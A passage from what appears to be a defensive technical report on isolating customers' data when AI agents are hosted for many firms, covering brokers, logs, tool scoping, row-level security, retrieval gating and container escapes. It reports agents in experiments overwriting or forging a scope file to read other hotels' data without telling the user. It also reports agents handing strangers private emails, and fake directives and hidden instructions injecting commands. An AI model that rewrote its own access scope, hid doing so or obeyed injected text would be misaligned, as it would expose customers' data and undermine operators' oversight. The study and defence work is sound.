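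Pirch and colleagues used each project's recommended default settings and counted an attack as successful if it worked once in three attempts, so a careful operator might do better. The model also made some difference, since when they repeated the session attack on IronClaw with GPT-5.5, it didn't succeed within their token budget. But a sandbox around the whole agent cannot separate two users whose sessions are both inside it, which is probably why NemoClaw did no better than the others on this test.

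### Shared brokers and logs

Larger services often pass messages through a broker, a program such as RabbitMQ or Redis that forwards messages between other programs. All 40 firms' containers need a network connection to the broker, so network namespaces can't keep the firms' messages apart and the broker has to do it. If every agent logs in with the same password and full permissions, firm A's captured agent can read from firm B's queue. An obscure queue name gives little protection, because the attacker may be able to guess it or list all the queues.

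RabbitMQ lets an operator create a separate virtual host for each firm, with its own queues and permissions. Redis has numbered databases, but they don't separate publish-and-subscribe messages. A subscriber connected to one database also receives messages published from another, so the operator has to restrict each login to particular channels instead. With any broker, the login should determine which firm a message belongs to. A program that takes the firm's name from the message body repeats Ash's mistake with the display name.

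General security frameworks may offer operators little guidance on this. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. Coverage of data leakage averaged 1.34 on a three-point scale, below the minimum of 2 they had expected, and only one of the nine threat categories scored lower. They drew up the threats with the help of a generative model and had a specialist review them, so the scores are best read as a rough indication.

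Logs can undo the separation by collecting everyone's text in one place. NanoClaw's first design moved failed messages from all groups into a single `errors` directory and recorded every message operation in one log file. Ordinary groups had no mount for either, but the main group had access to the project root. According to NanoClaw, that access included other groups' folders, and it presumably covered the logs as well.

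A host may run into the same problem if it gives a support agent access to the logs to find out why messages are failing. The support agent can then read fragments of messages from all 40 firms. Firm A's captured agent can also attack the support agent by sending a message that is bound to fail and contains instructions for whoever reads the error. Keeping separate logs for each firm and leaving out message text by default would reduce both risks.

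The agent should not be able to change its logs either. Pirch and colleagues tampered with the log files of OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw, so an operator investigating a leak might not be able to trust the record. They recommend allowing the runtime only to add log entries and controlling who may read the logs.

### Agents with two audiences

Many agents serve people who aren't all allowed to see the same information, a case not covered so far. For example, an agent that manages its owner's email and also answers strangers can pass text between the owner and the strangers without breaking any technical rule.

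Shapira and colleagues recorded two such disclosures. In the first, a researcher who was not Ash's owner told it that time was running out and asked for a table of all emails since the previous day. Ash returned 124 records with senders and subject lines, most of which had nothing to do with the researcher. When asked for the contents, it also returned the text of nine unrelated emails.

In the second, the researchers planted a Social Security number, a bank account number and medical details in a fictional owner's mailbox, which an agent called Jarvis managed. Jarvis refused when a stranger asked for the Social Security number directly. The stranger then asked for a list of recent emails. Jarvis listed six and, on request, supplied their contents with the private details intact. When asked to check its list, it returned all 18 email conversations from the previous 12 hours.

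The study was designed to find out whether such failures can happen, so its counts don't measure how often they do. The researchers also gave the agents free use of a shell and no limits on their tools, and both disclosures came from Kimi K2.5, which newer models have since surpassed. Each agent already had its own virtual machine, and a stronger sandbox would not have prevented the disclosures, because the mailbox was available inside the machine and the stranger was allowed to talk to the agent.

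NanoClaw also acknowledges that a compromised agent can leak what it has learned in one conversation to any other chat it legitimately serves. An agent that serves *k* audiences can carry text between them in *k*(*k* − 1) directions, so an agent with two audiences has 2 possible leak paths, while a single agent serving all 40 firms has 1,560.

It is safest to let the agent access only what all its audiences may see. If firm A may see the set *V*<sub>A</sub> and firm B the set *V*<sub>B</sub>, an agent that serves both should have access only to *V*<sub>A</sub> ∩ *V*<sub>B</sub>. The group with only the shared project folder, described earlier, follows this rule.

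Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for Slack, uses a version of this separation within one organisation. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works*, an administrator sets the agent's access for each channel, and everyone in that channel gets the same access regardless of their personal permissions. Anyone in the channel can also open the full record of a session, including every tool call. The administrator therefore has to choose access that suits the least privileged member, and adding someone to a channel gives them access to everything the agent can reach from it. In a private channel, the agent can read what it learned in public channels, but what it saves to memory stays in the private channel's own store.

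Sometimes the intersection is too small to be useful. An accountant who works for two firms may want an agent that can read both sets of books. An operator can instead run two agents, each with access to one firm, and control what they send each other. NanoClaw lets an operator hold every message from one agent to another until a person approves it. Without such a policy, messages between connected agents pass freely.

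Approval works best when the messages are few and short. The reviewer must notice when an innocent-looking sentence reveals firm B's margins, and may stop reading closely after fifty harmless messages. A fixed form is easier to check than free text. If the agents can exchange only a date and a yes or no, a captured agent can still leak a little information with each message, but sending a contract that way would take a very long time.

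## Why must tools and databases enforce the boundary too?

Suppose firm A's agent runs in a flawless container that mounts only firm A's folder, and has its own message queues and session store. An employee asks when the lease on the Leeds office ends. The agent calls `get_contracts`, a tool that runs outside the container because it needs a database password the agent shouldn't see. The tool logs in with an account that can read the contracts of all 40 firms and returns whatever rows match the query.

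The container does not block that query, because the agent must be able to reach the tool. Requests for firm A's lease and firm B's merger agreement leave the container as the same kind of network message. *D*, the set of database rows the agent can reach, therefore still covers all 40 firms.

### Everything the credential covers

Many services let the caller name the customer, as in `get_contracts(firm, limit)`. The service checks that the caller may see that firm, then returns its contracts. For a captured agent that calls such a tool, Baig and colleagues give the reachable rows as

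Reachable(*p*) = ⋃<sub>*t* ∈ *E*(*p*)</sub> Rows(*t*)

Here *p* is the person or program whose credential the agent uses, *E*(*p*) is the set of tenants that credential covers, and Rows(*t*) is the set of all rows belonging to tenant *t*.

If each firm has 5,000 documents, a captured agent using an employee's credential that covers only firm A exposes 5,000 documents. With the credential of an outside accountant who works for three firms, it exposes 15,000, even if the accountant asked about only one of them. If the tool uses a single service account for everybody, any captured agent exposes all 200,000.

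The check works well for ordinary software because the program's code determines which customer each request names. To change that, an attacker has to alter the code or steal the credential. An agent's arguments come from a model that may have just read a stranger's attachment, so the attacker only has to write some text. The check then passes because the credential covers firm B, and the logs show an authorised request.

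Baig and colleagues define a stochastic deputy by three conditions: it has authority over more than the current request needs and chooses which part to use, its choice can differ between identical runs, and it receives instructions and data through the same channel. A programmer could fix Hardy's compiler, the original confused deputy, by making it check whose authority it was using. A model given the same rule reads it alongside the attacker's text and may follow that text instead. Testing can't rule this out, because a run of clean trials only limits how often the model is likely to fail, so the remaining option is to take away the authority the request doesn't need.

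### Removing the customer from the request

Baig and colleagues built their design for a hotel management service. Its agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for describing tools to a model and passing its calls to them. Applied to the 40 firms, the design has five parts:

1. No tool lets the agent name a customer. `get_contracts(firm, limit)` becomes `get_contracts(limit)`, so even an attacker with full control of the agent can't write a valid call that asks for firm B.
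2. The scope, meaning the set of tenants whose data the request may touch, comes from a signed token. When an employee logs in, an identity provider lists the firms they may see and signs the list with a private key. The tool server verifies the signature and ignores anything else in the request that claims an identity.
3. The database, or one module that every query must go through, adds the filter for those firms. Whoever writes the next tool can't forget it.
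4. The same filter applies to every table that a query joins.
5. A single output function masks personal details before any result reaches the model.

A signature only helps if the server reads the signed list correctly. During development, Baig and colleagues found that their code accepted digits from any script, so a group name written with Arabic-Indic numerals gave access to the same tenant as the ordinary name. An administrator reviewing the list would have seen two different groups. The code now accepts only the digits 0 to 9. The deployed server rejected all seven requests with missing, altered or badly signed credentials. They did not test whether it accepted valid credentials.

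Joined tables are easy to overlook. A query for a hotel's bookings often fetches each guest's name and telephone number from a second table, and a filter on the bookings doesn't restrict that table. This leaks data only if one tenant's record can point to another's. In the hotel system, about two fifths of the relationships between tables crossed a tenant boundary at least once. In the worst relationship, 15.72% of rows crossed one, because hotels shared a guest registry and one hotel's booking could point to a guest record that another hotel had created. Another relationship starting from the same table crossed a boundary in only 0.0014% of rows, so a developer would have trouble guessing which joins were dangerous.

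The output function masks telephone numbers, email addresses and most of a date of birth, but leaves guests' names because a receptionist needs them. It decides what to mask by column name, which works better for a guest list than for a contract, where a telephone number may be in the middle of the text in a column called `body`.

None of the five parts determines which of an accountant's three firms the current task concerns. When a tool requires a firm, Baig and colleagues let the agent choose from a list of permitted firms, and the server checks the choice. A captured agent can choose any of the three, so it can still reach 15,000 documents. The host could reduce this to 5,000 by having the accountant pick a firm on the login page and issuing a token for that firm alone.

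### What a bypass yields

Row-level security is a database feature that limits every query to the rows the caller may see. PostgreSQL and SQL Server both include it. An administrator attaches a policy to the contracts table, and the tool server records the scope when it opens a connection. `SELECT * FROM contracts` then returns only firm A's contracts, even though the query contains no filter.

MySQL has no such feature, so Baig and colleagues imitated it with views, which are stored queries that behave like tables. Each view includes the tenant filter, and the tool's account may read the views but not the tables underneath. The alternative is to put the filter in application code. In their version, one module accepts only queries from a builder that always adds the filter, and a programmer who passes it raw SQL gets an error.

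| | Filter in the database | Filter in application code |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the database | A policy or view for each table | None |
| A programmer forgets the filter | The database applies it anyway | The program stops with an error |
| Some code opens its own connection with the tool's login | The database still filters the rows or refuses the query | The code can read every tenant's rows |

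Putting the tenant filter in either an application module or the database keeps developers from forgetting it, which is probably the most common mistake. But if the filter is only in the module, the application's login can still read every row, so a maintenance script or an injected database command that bypasses the module can too. An agent that writes its own SQL, as many data analysis agents do, needs the filter in the database.

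Even with row-level security policies in place, the tool's database login must not be exempt from them. PostgreSQL doesn't apply its policies to superusers or, normally, to the table's owner. In MySQL, the tenant scope is kept in a session variable that any SQL running on the connection can change, whereas SQL Server can make the equivalent value read-only until the connection closes.

The hotel service uses the weaker version because changing the production database requires separate approval. Baig and colleagues saw the stronger version refuse a forbidden query, but only on a local copy.

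A host can also avoid filters by giving each firm its own tables or database, with a separate login. AWS's *Enforcing tenant isolation* gives dedicated tables as an example, and advises builders to look for every point where a request can reach resources and check whether the request crosses a tenant boundary. Separate databases may well be worth the trouble for 40 large firms, but the cost of running them would be hard to justify for thousands of small customers.

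### An experiment with three tool designs

Baig and colleagues ran 373 trials with eight model configurations to test whether removing the argument changes what real agents do. Each agent worked for a user who was entitled to see three hotels but was currently working in one. Some agents used a tool with a hotel argument, which the server checked correctly, and others used a tool without it. A third group had the argument plus a standing instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data.

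In some trials, the user made a plausible request for the same figures for another hotel, saying they were preparing a comparison. Others contained a fake system directive or an instruction hidden in a guest's note. A trial counted as a leak if the server's log showed that the agent had received another hotel's rows, whatever the agent said it had done.

| Tool design, plausible requests only | Trials | Agent visibly tried to read another hotel | Leaks |
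|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel argument, correctly checked | 41 | 26 | 26 |
| No hotel argument | 56 | 24 | 12 |
| Hotel argument plus a prompt rule | 33 | 0 | 0 |

With the argument, all 26 attempts succeeded. In the other 15 trials, the agent made no attempt. Several agents wrote that the user might not be authorised to see the figures, then supplied them anyway.

The results with the argument varied greatly by model:

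| Model | Plausible request | Fake system directive | Instruction hidden in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 18 of 18 leaked | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3 of 3 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| GPT-5.6, three versions | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

Claude Opus 5 resisted every injection but still leaked data in every trial with a plausible request. Those requests contained no hidden text to detect, and the model could not determine whether the user was allowed to make the comparison. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini followed every fake directive, while GPT-5.6 followed none, so a host that relies on such behaviour has to test it again whenever it changes models.

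#### Agents that rewrote their own scope

When the tool had no hotel argument, the server never accepted a call that named another hotel. The 12 leaks happened because the test setup kept the scope in an ordinary text file and the agents involved had a shell that could write files. Seven overwrote the file with another hotel's identifier, and five created a new scope file and started the tool with it. None mentioned this in their answer to the user.

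Gemini 3.1 Pro caused 11 of the 12 leaks, in 13 trials, and GPT-5.4-mini caused the other. Claude didn't leak in any trial, though several Claude agents considered editing the file and decided against it. Baig and colleagues suspected that shell access explained the difference, so they ran Claude 15 times with a shell and 15 times without. It leaked in none of those runs. An agent can leak this way only if it can write the file, but whether it does depends on the model.

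The production design keeps the scope in the signed token, which an agent can't forge without the identity provider's private key. Removing the argument therefore helps little if the agent can still change the scope. An operator can check whether the agent's shell can change anything the tool server uses to decide whose data to return.

The forgeries were also hard to detect afterwards. The first detector flagged unfamiliar file paths, so it found the five new files but missed the seven that agents had edited in place. Some agents used the session file of a neighbouring trial, and the server's log then attributed their calls to that trial. On a shared host, the same misattribution could make firm B appear responsible for what firm A's agent did.

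#### How much the prompt rule achieved

No leaks occurred in 33 trials with the prompt rule, which is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 10%. But 15 of those trials used GPT-5.6, which had declined the same requests without the rule. The evidence that the rule helped comes from Claude, whose leaks fell from 18 of 18 trials to 0 of 18. That is a large effect, although 18 trials without a leak are compatible with a true rate of up to about 18%. Baig and colleagues didn't test the rule on Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4-mini, which had followed every fake directive. The rule takes almost no effort to add and seems worth including, but the agent can still reach all the same data.

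#### How far the results transfer

All the leaked rows belonged to hotels that the user was entitled to see, so the experiment measured whether agents stay within the current task, not whether they can reach data the user isn't entitled to see. If an employee of firm A has a credential only for firm A, the ordinary check would block a request for firm B's data. The result applies to the 40 firms if the tools share one account with broad access, or if a user works for several firms.

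Three of the four researchers work for Fandaqah, the company that operates the hotel service, so they have an interest in the design looking sound. They do report several results that count against it, including two earlier performance claims they withdrew. Still, they studied one system, didn't compare it with a rival design, and share their data only on request.

### Filtering a document search

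Agents often search for documents by meaning instead of by name. The service splits each document into chunks and converts each chunk into a list of numbers, so that chunks with similar meanings have similar numbers. It returns the chunks whose numbers are closest to the question's. If an employee of firm A asks for a typical termination clause, the closest chunk may come from firm B's contract.

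*Securing the Agent*, by two researchers at Red Hat, expresses the remedy as a second condition on the search. For a user *u* and a query *q*, the service should return only

{*d* ∈ *D* : relevance(*q*, *d*) > *θ* and *P*(*u*, *d*) = permit}

In this formula, *D* is the whole document collection, *θ* is the minimum relevance, and *P* is the access policy. Retrieval gating means applying the policy during retrieval, before the model sees any text.

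The researchers tested the gate on their three invented tenants: a finance, an engineering and a legal department. Without the gate, 98% to 100% of the queries aimed at another tenant returned at least one of that tenant's chunks, and with it, none did. The high rate without the gate isn't surprising, since the queries asked about the other tenant's subjects and the search didn't consider ownership.

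The 90 prompt injection probes gave a similar result. Without the gate, 72 caused leaks when the user's own program managed the tool calls, and 56 did when the server managed them. With the gate, none caused leaks in either arrangement. The tests used GPT-4o mini, an old model, but this matters little for the gated result because the forbidden text never reached the model.

The gate added about 19 milliseconds to a search, including 14 to confirm the user's identity with a separate server. The model took three to seven seconds to answer, so a user wouldn't notice the delay.

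A gate in the user's own program also produced no leaks in the test, but a malicious user could modify the program and call the ungated search directly. So the server has to run the gate. In these tests, moving the whole loop of model and tool calls to the server added about three seconds per answer, far more than the gate itself did.

#### Filter first, then rank

Some databases can't apply the access policy while they search, so the service has to fetch the closest chunks from all tenants and then discard those the user isn't allowed to see. This leaks nothing, but few chunks may remain. The researchers fetched five times as many chunks as they needed and measured recall, the share of the relevant chunks that appeared among the first five results.

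| Chunks in the shared collection | Recall when filtering follows the search |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 |
| 50,000 | 0.002 |

The exact figures depend on the invented test data, but the cause is general. Suppose the 40 firms have the same number of contracts on similar subjects, and the service fetches 25 chunks before filtering them to return five. On average, fewer than one of the 25 will belong to firm A. The agent may then wrongly report that firm A has no termination clause, and an operator who receives enough complaints may be tempted to loosen the filter. Databases such as pgvector, Qdrant and Milvus can avoid the problem by applying the filter during the search.

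The gate also relies on correct labels. If someone uploads firm B's contract under firm A's name, the gate will deliver it to firm A. The researchers assume that the service labels every document correctly when it arrives and that nobody can change the label later. They also exclude attacks on the server and anything the model memorised during training. They built the gate into OGX, the open-source software they tested, and did not compare it with other products.

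### What filtering by a set of tenants costs

A database can find one firm's rows quickly if it has an index, a sorted list that shows where each firm's rows are. Filtering for several firms is harder if the list of firms is in a session variable. The obvious filter uses a function to check whether each row's firm number is in that list. The database then can't jump to the right part of the index, so it reads the whole index.

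Baig and colleagues measured this on a large table with a scope of three tenants. The obvious filter took 5,781 milliseconds. When they turned the list of tenants into a small temporary table and joined it to the large one, the database could look up each tenant in the index. This returned the same rows in 101 milliseconds, 57 times faster. Typing the three tenants directly into the query took 81 milliseconds, but then application code has to write the filter into every query. The join also needs an index on the tenant column, which about a fifth of the tables lacked.

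The version in production had a performance problem instead. Its queries slowed gradually as the scope grew to 10 tenants, where they took about 1.1 seconds, but they took 10 seconds for 15 tenants. Between those sizes, the database's query planner, which decides how to carry out each query, had switched to a less suitable index. Filtered views, the safer design, were also faster, with the same query taking 0.9 seconds for 10 tenants and 1.5 seconds for 20.

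Most of the delay probably comes from this particular database rather than from isolation. The production filter also excludes deleted records, and no index covered both the tenant and the deletion date. Baig and colleagues expect such an index to remove most of the extra time, but they couldn't test this because they had only a read-only copy. A support team entitled to see all 40 firms would reach the threshold, but an employee of firm A, whose scope contains one firm, wouldn't.

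Missing tenant labels cause a less visible problem. In one busy table, more than three quarters of the rows had no tenant recorded, so the filter hid them from everyone. The filter fails closed, which protects confidentiality, but an agent that counts the table's rows will report a wrong total without warning.

### Connections that remember the last customer

Opening a database connection is slow, so most applications keep a pool of open connections and reuse them. Reuse is dangerous if the connection stores the scope. Suppose a request from firm B sets the scope to firm B and then returns the connection to the pool. If firm A's agent gets that connection next and nothing resets the scope, its query returns firm B's contracts. The SQL is correct, row-level security is working as designed, and the log shows nothing unusual.

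Baig and colleagues avoided this by opening a new connection for every request. They had assumed the added delay would be negligible, but measured it at 638 milliseconds per request, about 21 times as long as a typical query. Their connection went through a VPN, so the delay would be shorter for a server next to its database. They now think a pool that resets the scope each time it hands out a connection would be a better compromise, though they haven't built one.

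Such a pool should fail closed. If it clears the scope whenever a connection is returned, a request that doesn't set a new one gets no rows. PostgreSQL can also make a setting last only until the current transaction ends.

The connection between the agent and its tools can cause the same kind of leak. OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) describes a flaw, rated 7.1 out of 10 for severity, in versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 of the official MCP library for TypeScript. A server that reused one connection object for several clients could send one client's data to another.

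According to GitHub's *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026), one cause was a collision between message numbers. Each client numbers its requests to match answers to them. If firm A's and firm B's agents both send a request number 7 through the same connection object, the server can deliver firm B's answer to firm A. This can happen even if both agents asked only for their own data and the database filtered both queries correctly. The server therefore needs a separate connection object for each client.

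### Asana's connector

Asana, which makes project management software, offers an MCP server that lets AI assistants read a customer's tasks and projects and create new ones. In a quarterly filing to US regulators, Asana disclosed that a flaw in this feature in June 2025 had potentially made some customers' data accessible to its other users.

UpGuard (2025) gives a timeline based on Asana's notice to customers. Asana released the connector on 1 May, apparently with the bug already in it. It discovered the bug on 4 June, took the connector offline and corrected the code. On 16 June, it notified every customer with a user who had tried the connector. Asana said in the notice that the cause was not a hack, and UpGuard found no indication that anyone had viewed another customer's data.

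Asana's customer data was potentially accessible for about five weeks, but nobody has shown publicly that it reached the wrong customer. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* goes further than this evidence by calling the incident "a month of leaks", though it also notes that the exposure was limited to each user's access scope.

The case supports enforcing the boundary in the tool. The fault was in a server that many customers shared, so a customer that ran its own agent in a perfectly isolated container would have been just as exposed. The fault also required no prompt injection to leak data, since an assistant could have received another company's tasks while carrying out an ordinary request.

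Lyons, reporting for The Register, found no details of the coding error in Asana's incident report. The cause could have been a missing filter, a reused connection or something else, so the case isn't evidence that any particular design would have prevented the incident.

Asana kept logs, and customers could request those for their own users to check whether any data had crossed between accounts. It also asked customers to review what they had recently received through the connector and delete anything that belonged to someone else.

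## Where does a Linux container fail as a boundary between customers?

Private folders, separate queues and filtered databases protect firm B only while firm A's agent stays inside its container. Docker and similar programs build that container from several kernel features, and an operator can leave some of them out.

### What holds a process in

The namespaces described so far limit which files, message channels, network interfaces and running programs firm A's agent can see. Five other mechanisms restrict what it can do.

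Linux identifies users by number, and root, the administrator, is number 0. A user namespace gives a container its own numbering, so root inside firm A's container can correspond to an unprivileged user on the host, such as number 100,000. An agent that becomes root in its container and then escapes usually has no special rights on the host. If each firm has its own range of host numbers, ordinary file permissions can also keep the escaped agent out of firm B's files.

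A process has an administrator's powers inside its own user namespace, and these let it use kernel code otherwise reserved for root. Eventus Security describes a 2026 flaw in the kernel's packet filter that let any local user able to create a user namespace become root on the host. It is therefore safer to run the container in a user namespace but prevent the agent from creating new ones.

Linux divides root's power into roughly 40 capabilities, such as changing network settings or loading kernel modules. An agent that summarises contracts needs none of them. NanoClaw removes them all, runs the agent as an ordinary user, and sets a flag that stops a process from gaining privileges by starting another program. It also changes programs such as `su` so that they don't run as root when an ordinary user starts them. These measures don't protect against a kernel flaw that an ordinary user can exploit.

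Control groups limit the memory, processor time and number of processes a container can use. NanoClaw allows 2,048 processes per container by default, so an agent that endlessly starts copies of itself can't bring down the host. These limits keep the service running for other firms but don't hide one firm's data from another. They can also fail. *From Hypervisor to Container* (Baviskar, R and Nath, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on cloud isolation, reports an experiment in which containers moved work outside their control groups, used up to 200 times their allowance and cut their neighbours' performance by 95%.

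Seccomp filters system calls, the requests through which a program asks the kernel to do something. Docker's default filter blocks about 44 of the more than 300 calls in Linux. The agent can't use a blocked call to trigger a flaw in the kernel code behind it. But seccomp restricts operations, not data, according to UT Austin's slides. It can stop the agent from opening any file, but it can't distinguish firm A's file from firm B's.

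Mandatory access control systems, most commonly AppArmor and SELinux, add rules that even root inside the container can't override. SELinux can give each firm's processes and files a matching label. Like Landlock, it can then block access to a folder that an operator mounted by mistake. The kernel enforces these rules too, so an attacker who controls the kernel can switch them off.

### One kernel for all 40 firms

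All the containers on a machine send their system calls to the same kernel, which can read all of the machine's memory and disks. A single kernel flaw can therefore defeat the isolation between containers and expose the data of every customer on that machine. *eBPF-PATROL* (2025) calls this kind of separation "soft isolation".

The security firm Theori disclosed such a flaw, called Copy Fail, on 29 April 2026. According to CERT/CC's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026), any local user could change the kernel's in-memory copy of any file they could read, and use this to become root. The error had been in the kernel since 2017, and a researcher found it with help from an AI-based tool. The kernel never wrote the changes to disk, so software that checks files for tampering did not detect them.

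The in-memory copies are in the page cache, which all containers share. Microsoft (2026) warns that the flaw could therefore affect other containers as well as the host. On a vulnerable kernel, firm A's captured agent could in principle alter the cached copy of the agent program that all NanoClaw containers share, and firm B's agent would then run the altered copy. The read-only mount wouldn't prevent this, because the flaw bypasses the check that makes it read-only.

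Standard hardening didn't block the attack either. *Local Stops Meaning Local When the Kernel Has Roommates* (2026) reports tests on Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines. Kubernetes's strictest standard security policy and the default seccomp filter both allowed access to the vulnerable cryptography interface. CERT-EU's *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel ("Copy Fail")* (2026) recommends blocking that interface in every container, even on patched machines. Few programs need the interface, so blocking it disrupts little.

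The benefit of user namespaces is less clear. In dragonsreach.it's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026), an engineer who runs build machines for the GNOME project tested the public exploit in rootless containers, which an ordinary user starts with the help of a user namespace. The kernel blocked the final step to root. But a commenter in the Hacker News thread *CVE-2026-31431* replied that the exploit had still altered the shared cache, and that a different exploit might use that change. The comment matters more to firm B than the test does, because an attacker who can alter a program that firm B runs may not need root on the host.

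### What no namespace hides

The kernel presents much of its state as files in `/proc` and `/sys`. Namespaces restrict some of these files to the container's own information, such as its list of running processes, but other files describe the whole machine. In an ordinary Docker container, `/proc/meminfo` gives the host's memory use, `/proc/loadavg` gives the combined load of all containers, and `/proc/sys/fs/file-nr` counts entries in the host's shared table of open files. Firm A's agent could use these numbers to work out when the other firms are busy, though not to read the text of firm B's contract. Another file contains an identifier that stays the same until the machine restarts, so an attacker who rents several containers can tell which ones share a host.

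In *ContainerLeaks* (2017), Gao and colleagues found files of this kind in five commercial container clouds. They also showed how an attacker could read the host's power consumption and run heavy work at its peaks, which could overload the power supply. In 2020, kernel developers restricted the energy readings to root after other researchers used them to recover encryption keys. Docker began hiding these readings from containers in 2023. Linux has also added a namespace for some of its clocks, but the memory and load figures still describe the host unless the operator installs software that replaces them.

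Containers that run on the same processor may also share its caches, which are small areas of fast memory. A process can sometimes infer which memory another process has used by timing its own memory accesses, and in favourable cases it can recover an encryption key. Baviskar and colleagues rate the threat these attacks pose to confidentiality at 5 out of 5, one point higher than for a container escape. One defence they survey reserves part of the cache for sensitive data and slows the system by 5.9%. Detectors for these attacks reach up to 99.51% accuracy in tests, but they can raise an alarm only after the leak has begun.

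### Faults in the software that builds containers

Docker, Kubernetes and many other systems use a program called runc to start containers. It usually runs as root on the host and handles files from the container image (the package of programs and data a container starts from), which an attacker may have supplied.

In January 2024, runc's developers fixed a flaw (CVE-2024-21626) that left a host directory open to new containers. A process could use that directory to reach the rest of the host's files. In November 2025, they fixed three more flaws. Sarai (2025) explains in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* that all three let a malicious container write to files in `/proc` that control the whole host. The fixes took more than 20 patches, released in runc 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and a test version of 1.4.0. Two other programs that start containers, youki and crun, appeared to have similar flaws.

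To exploit the 2025 flaws, an attacker had to influence how the container was set up, for example by supplying its image. Firm A's captured agent couldn't do that from inside a container the host had built, but it could if the service let it build and start its own images, as some coding agents do.

None of the defences fully stopped all three flaws. User namespaces stopped two, and running runc itself without root privileges blocked most of the third. AppArmor's usual profile stopped only the first flaw, and SELinux's default policy stopped only the second. The third could disable either AppArmor or SELinux. LXC is an older container system, and its developers consider any container without a user namespace fundamentally insecure, so they don't treat escapes from one as security bugs.

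Fixed flaws can also return. *Bulkhead* (2026) traces a runc flaw that developers fixed after its discovery in 2019. They accidentally reintroduced it in 2021 while fixing a different flaw, and nobody disclosed this until 2023.

Extra components can add their own flaws. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives containers access to graphics processors, and part of it runs as root on the host. *NVIDIAScape*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, describes a flaw in the toolkit that could let a malicious image take control of the host and reach the data of every customer on it. Wiz reported the flaw, rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity, in May 2025, and NVIDIA announced it in July, with a fix in version 1.17.8. Wiz had disclosed a similar flaw in the toolkit the year before. Many agents call their model over the network, so the machines that run them can often do without the toolkit.

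### Kernel flaws and the wait for a patch

UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* lists nine entries dated between mid-May and early July 2026. Eight are flaws that let a local user become root, and one allows an escape from a virtual machine. All nine had public exploit code and a patch. The university recorded actual attacks using two of them, Copy Fail and Bad Epoll.

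A patch helps only after the operator installs it, and attackers can study it in the meantime. *Ubuntu Container Escape Vulnerability Gets Public Exploit Before Kernel Patch Arrives* (Whittaker, 2026) describes one such delay. *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a case where the exploit appeared before any fix. The table compares these two cases with Copy Fail and an older flaw that CSA Singapore and Field Effect describe.

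| Flaw | Fix in the main Linux kernel | Exploit public, or attacks confirmed | Patches at that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail | 1 April 2026 | 29 April 2026 | No distribution had released a fixed package |
| CVE-2026-80521, in local sockets | 6 August 2026 | 22 September 2026 | Ubuntu 24.04 and 26.04 still vulnerable |
| One of six flaws made public in October | None by 26 October 2026 | By 26 October 2026 | None merged |
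| CVE-2022-0492, in control groups | 2022 | Attacks confirmed by 2 June 2026 | Available for about four years |

The public exploit for Copy Fail appeared 28 days after the fix, and the one for the socket flaw appeared 47 days after. For those 75 days in total, anyone could read a fix that the operator of an Ubuntu 24.04 host couldn't yet install as a normal update. If the 40 firms' five takeovers a year are spread evenly, about one would fall within those 75 days. Most attackers who inject text into an email probably can't turn a kernel patch into an exploit, so the risk from those days alone is much smaller than one escape a year. The risk rises once someone publishes a working exploit.

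The socket flaw is also harder to block than Copy Fail. Ordinary programs use local sockets to communicate with each other, so a seccomp filter that blocked them would break much of what an agent runs. Until the patch arrives, the operator can move the customers with the most sensitive data to other machines or accept the risk.

Attacks using the control group flaw succeeded on machines whose operators had not installed a fix from 2022. Field Effect adds that the kernel's version number doesn't show whether a machine is safe, because Linux distributions often add fixes to older versions. Operators have to check the distributor's notice.

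### Which defences worked

Baviskar and colleagues report a 2018 study in which 56.82% of 88 typical exploits succeeded against containers with default settings. The study found that capabilities, seccomp and mandatory access control did more than namespaces and control groups to prevent an attacker from gaining root. The percentage is too old to describe today's defaults, but the comparison still makes sense, because namespaces change what a process sees, while the first three mechanisms can stop it from reaching the faulty code.

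The survey also gives results for stronger defences:

| Defence | Reported result |
|---|---|
| User namespaces with a redesigned runc | Blocked 7 of 9 exploits |
| Confine, which derives a seccomp filter from a program's code | Removed at least 145 system calls and blocked 51 known kernel flaws |
| SHARD, which exposes only the kernel code that a program needs | Stopped 90% of attacks and slowed programs by 0% to 36% |
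| Scanning images before use | Detected 3 of 28 exploits |
| Scanning plus monitoring of running containers | Detected 24 of 28 exploits |

The tests used different exploits, so the rows can't be ranked. The user namespace result matches Sarai's analysis of the 2025 runc flaws, but the nine exploits behind that result all depended on host components exposed inside containers, so it is weak evidence about flaws like Copy Fail.

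Tailored seccomp filters are difficult to use with agents. Confine analyses a program's code to find which system calls it needs, but Baviskar and colleagues note that such analysis works poorly for interpreted languages. An agent with a shell may also write and run a new Python script for every task, so nobody can analyse the code in advance. A tailored filter suits a fixed tool server better. For the agent, the operator can start from the default filter and also block interfaces that ordinary scripts rarely need, such as the one behind Copy Fail.

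Commercial services vary in how many of these protections they use. In a study of five container platforms, some containers had seccomp switched off. On all five, researchers could find the kernel's location in memory, which Linux randomises to make attacks harder. Escaping was still difficult because the containers had little access to important host files.

### Settings that remove the boundary

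An attacker doesn't need to exploit a flaw if the operator has given the container access to the host. Operators often do this because a program fails inside a restricted container and granting a broad permission is the quickest way to make it work.

| Setting | What it gives a captured agent | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged mode | All capabilities and access to the host's devices, without the usual seccomp and AppArmor limits | Grant the one capability or device needed |
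| Docker's control socket | The power to start a container with the host's disk mounted | A small service that performs a few fixed actions |
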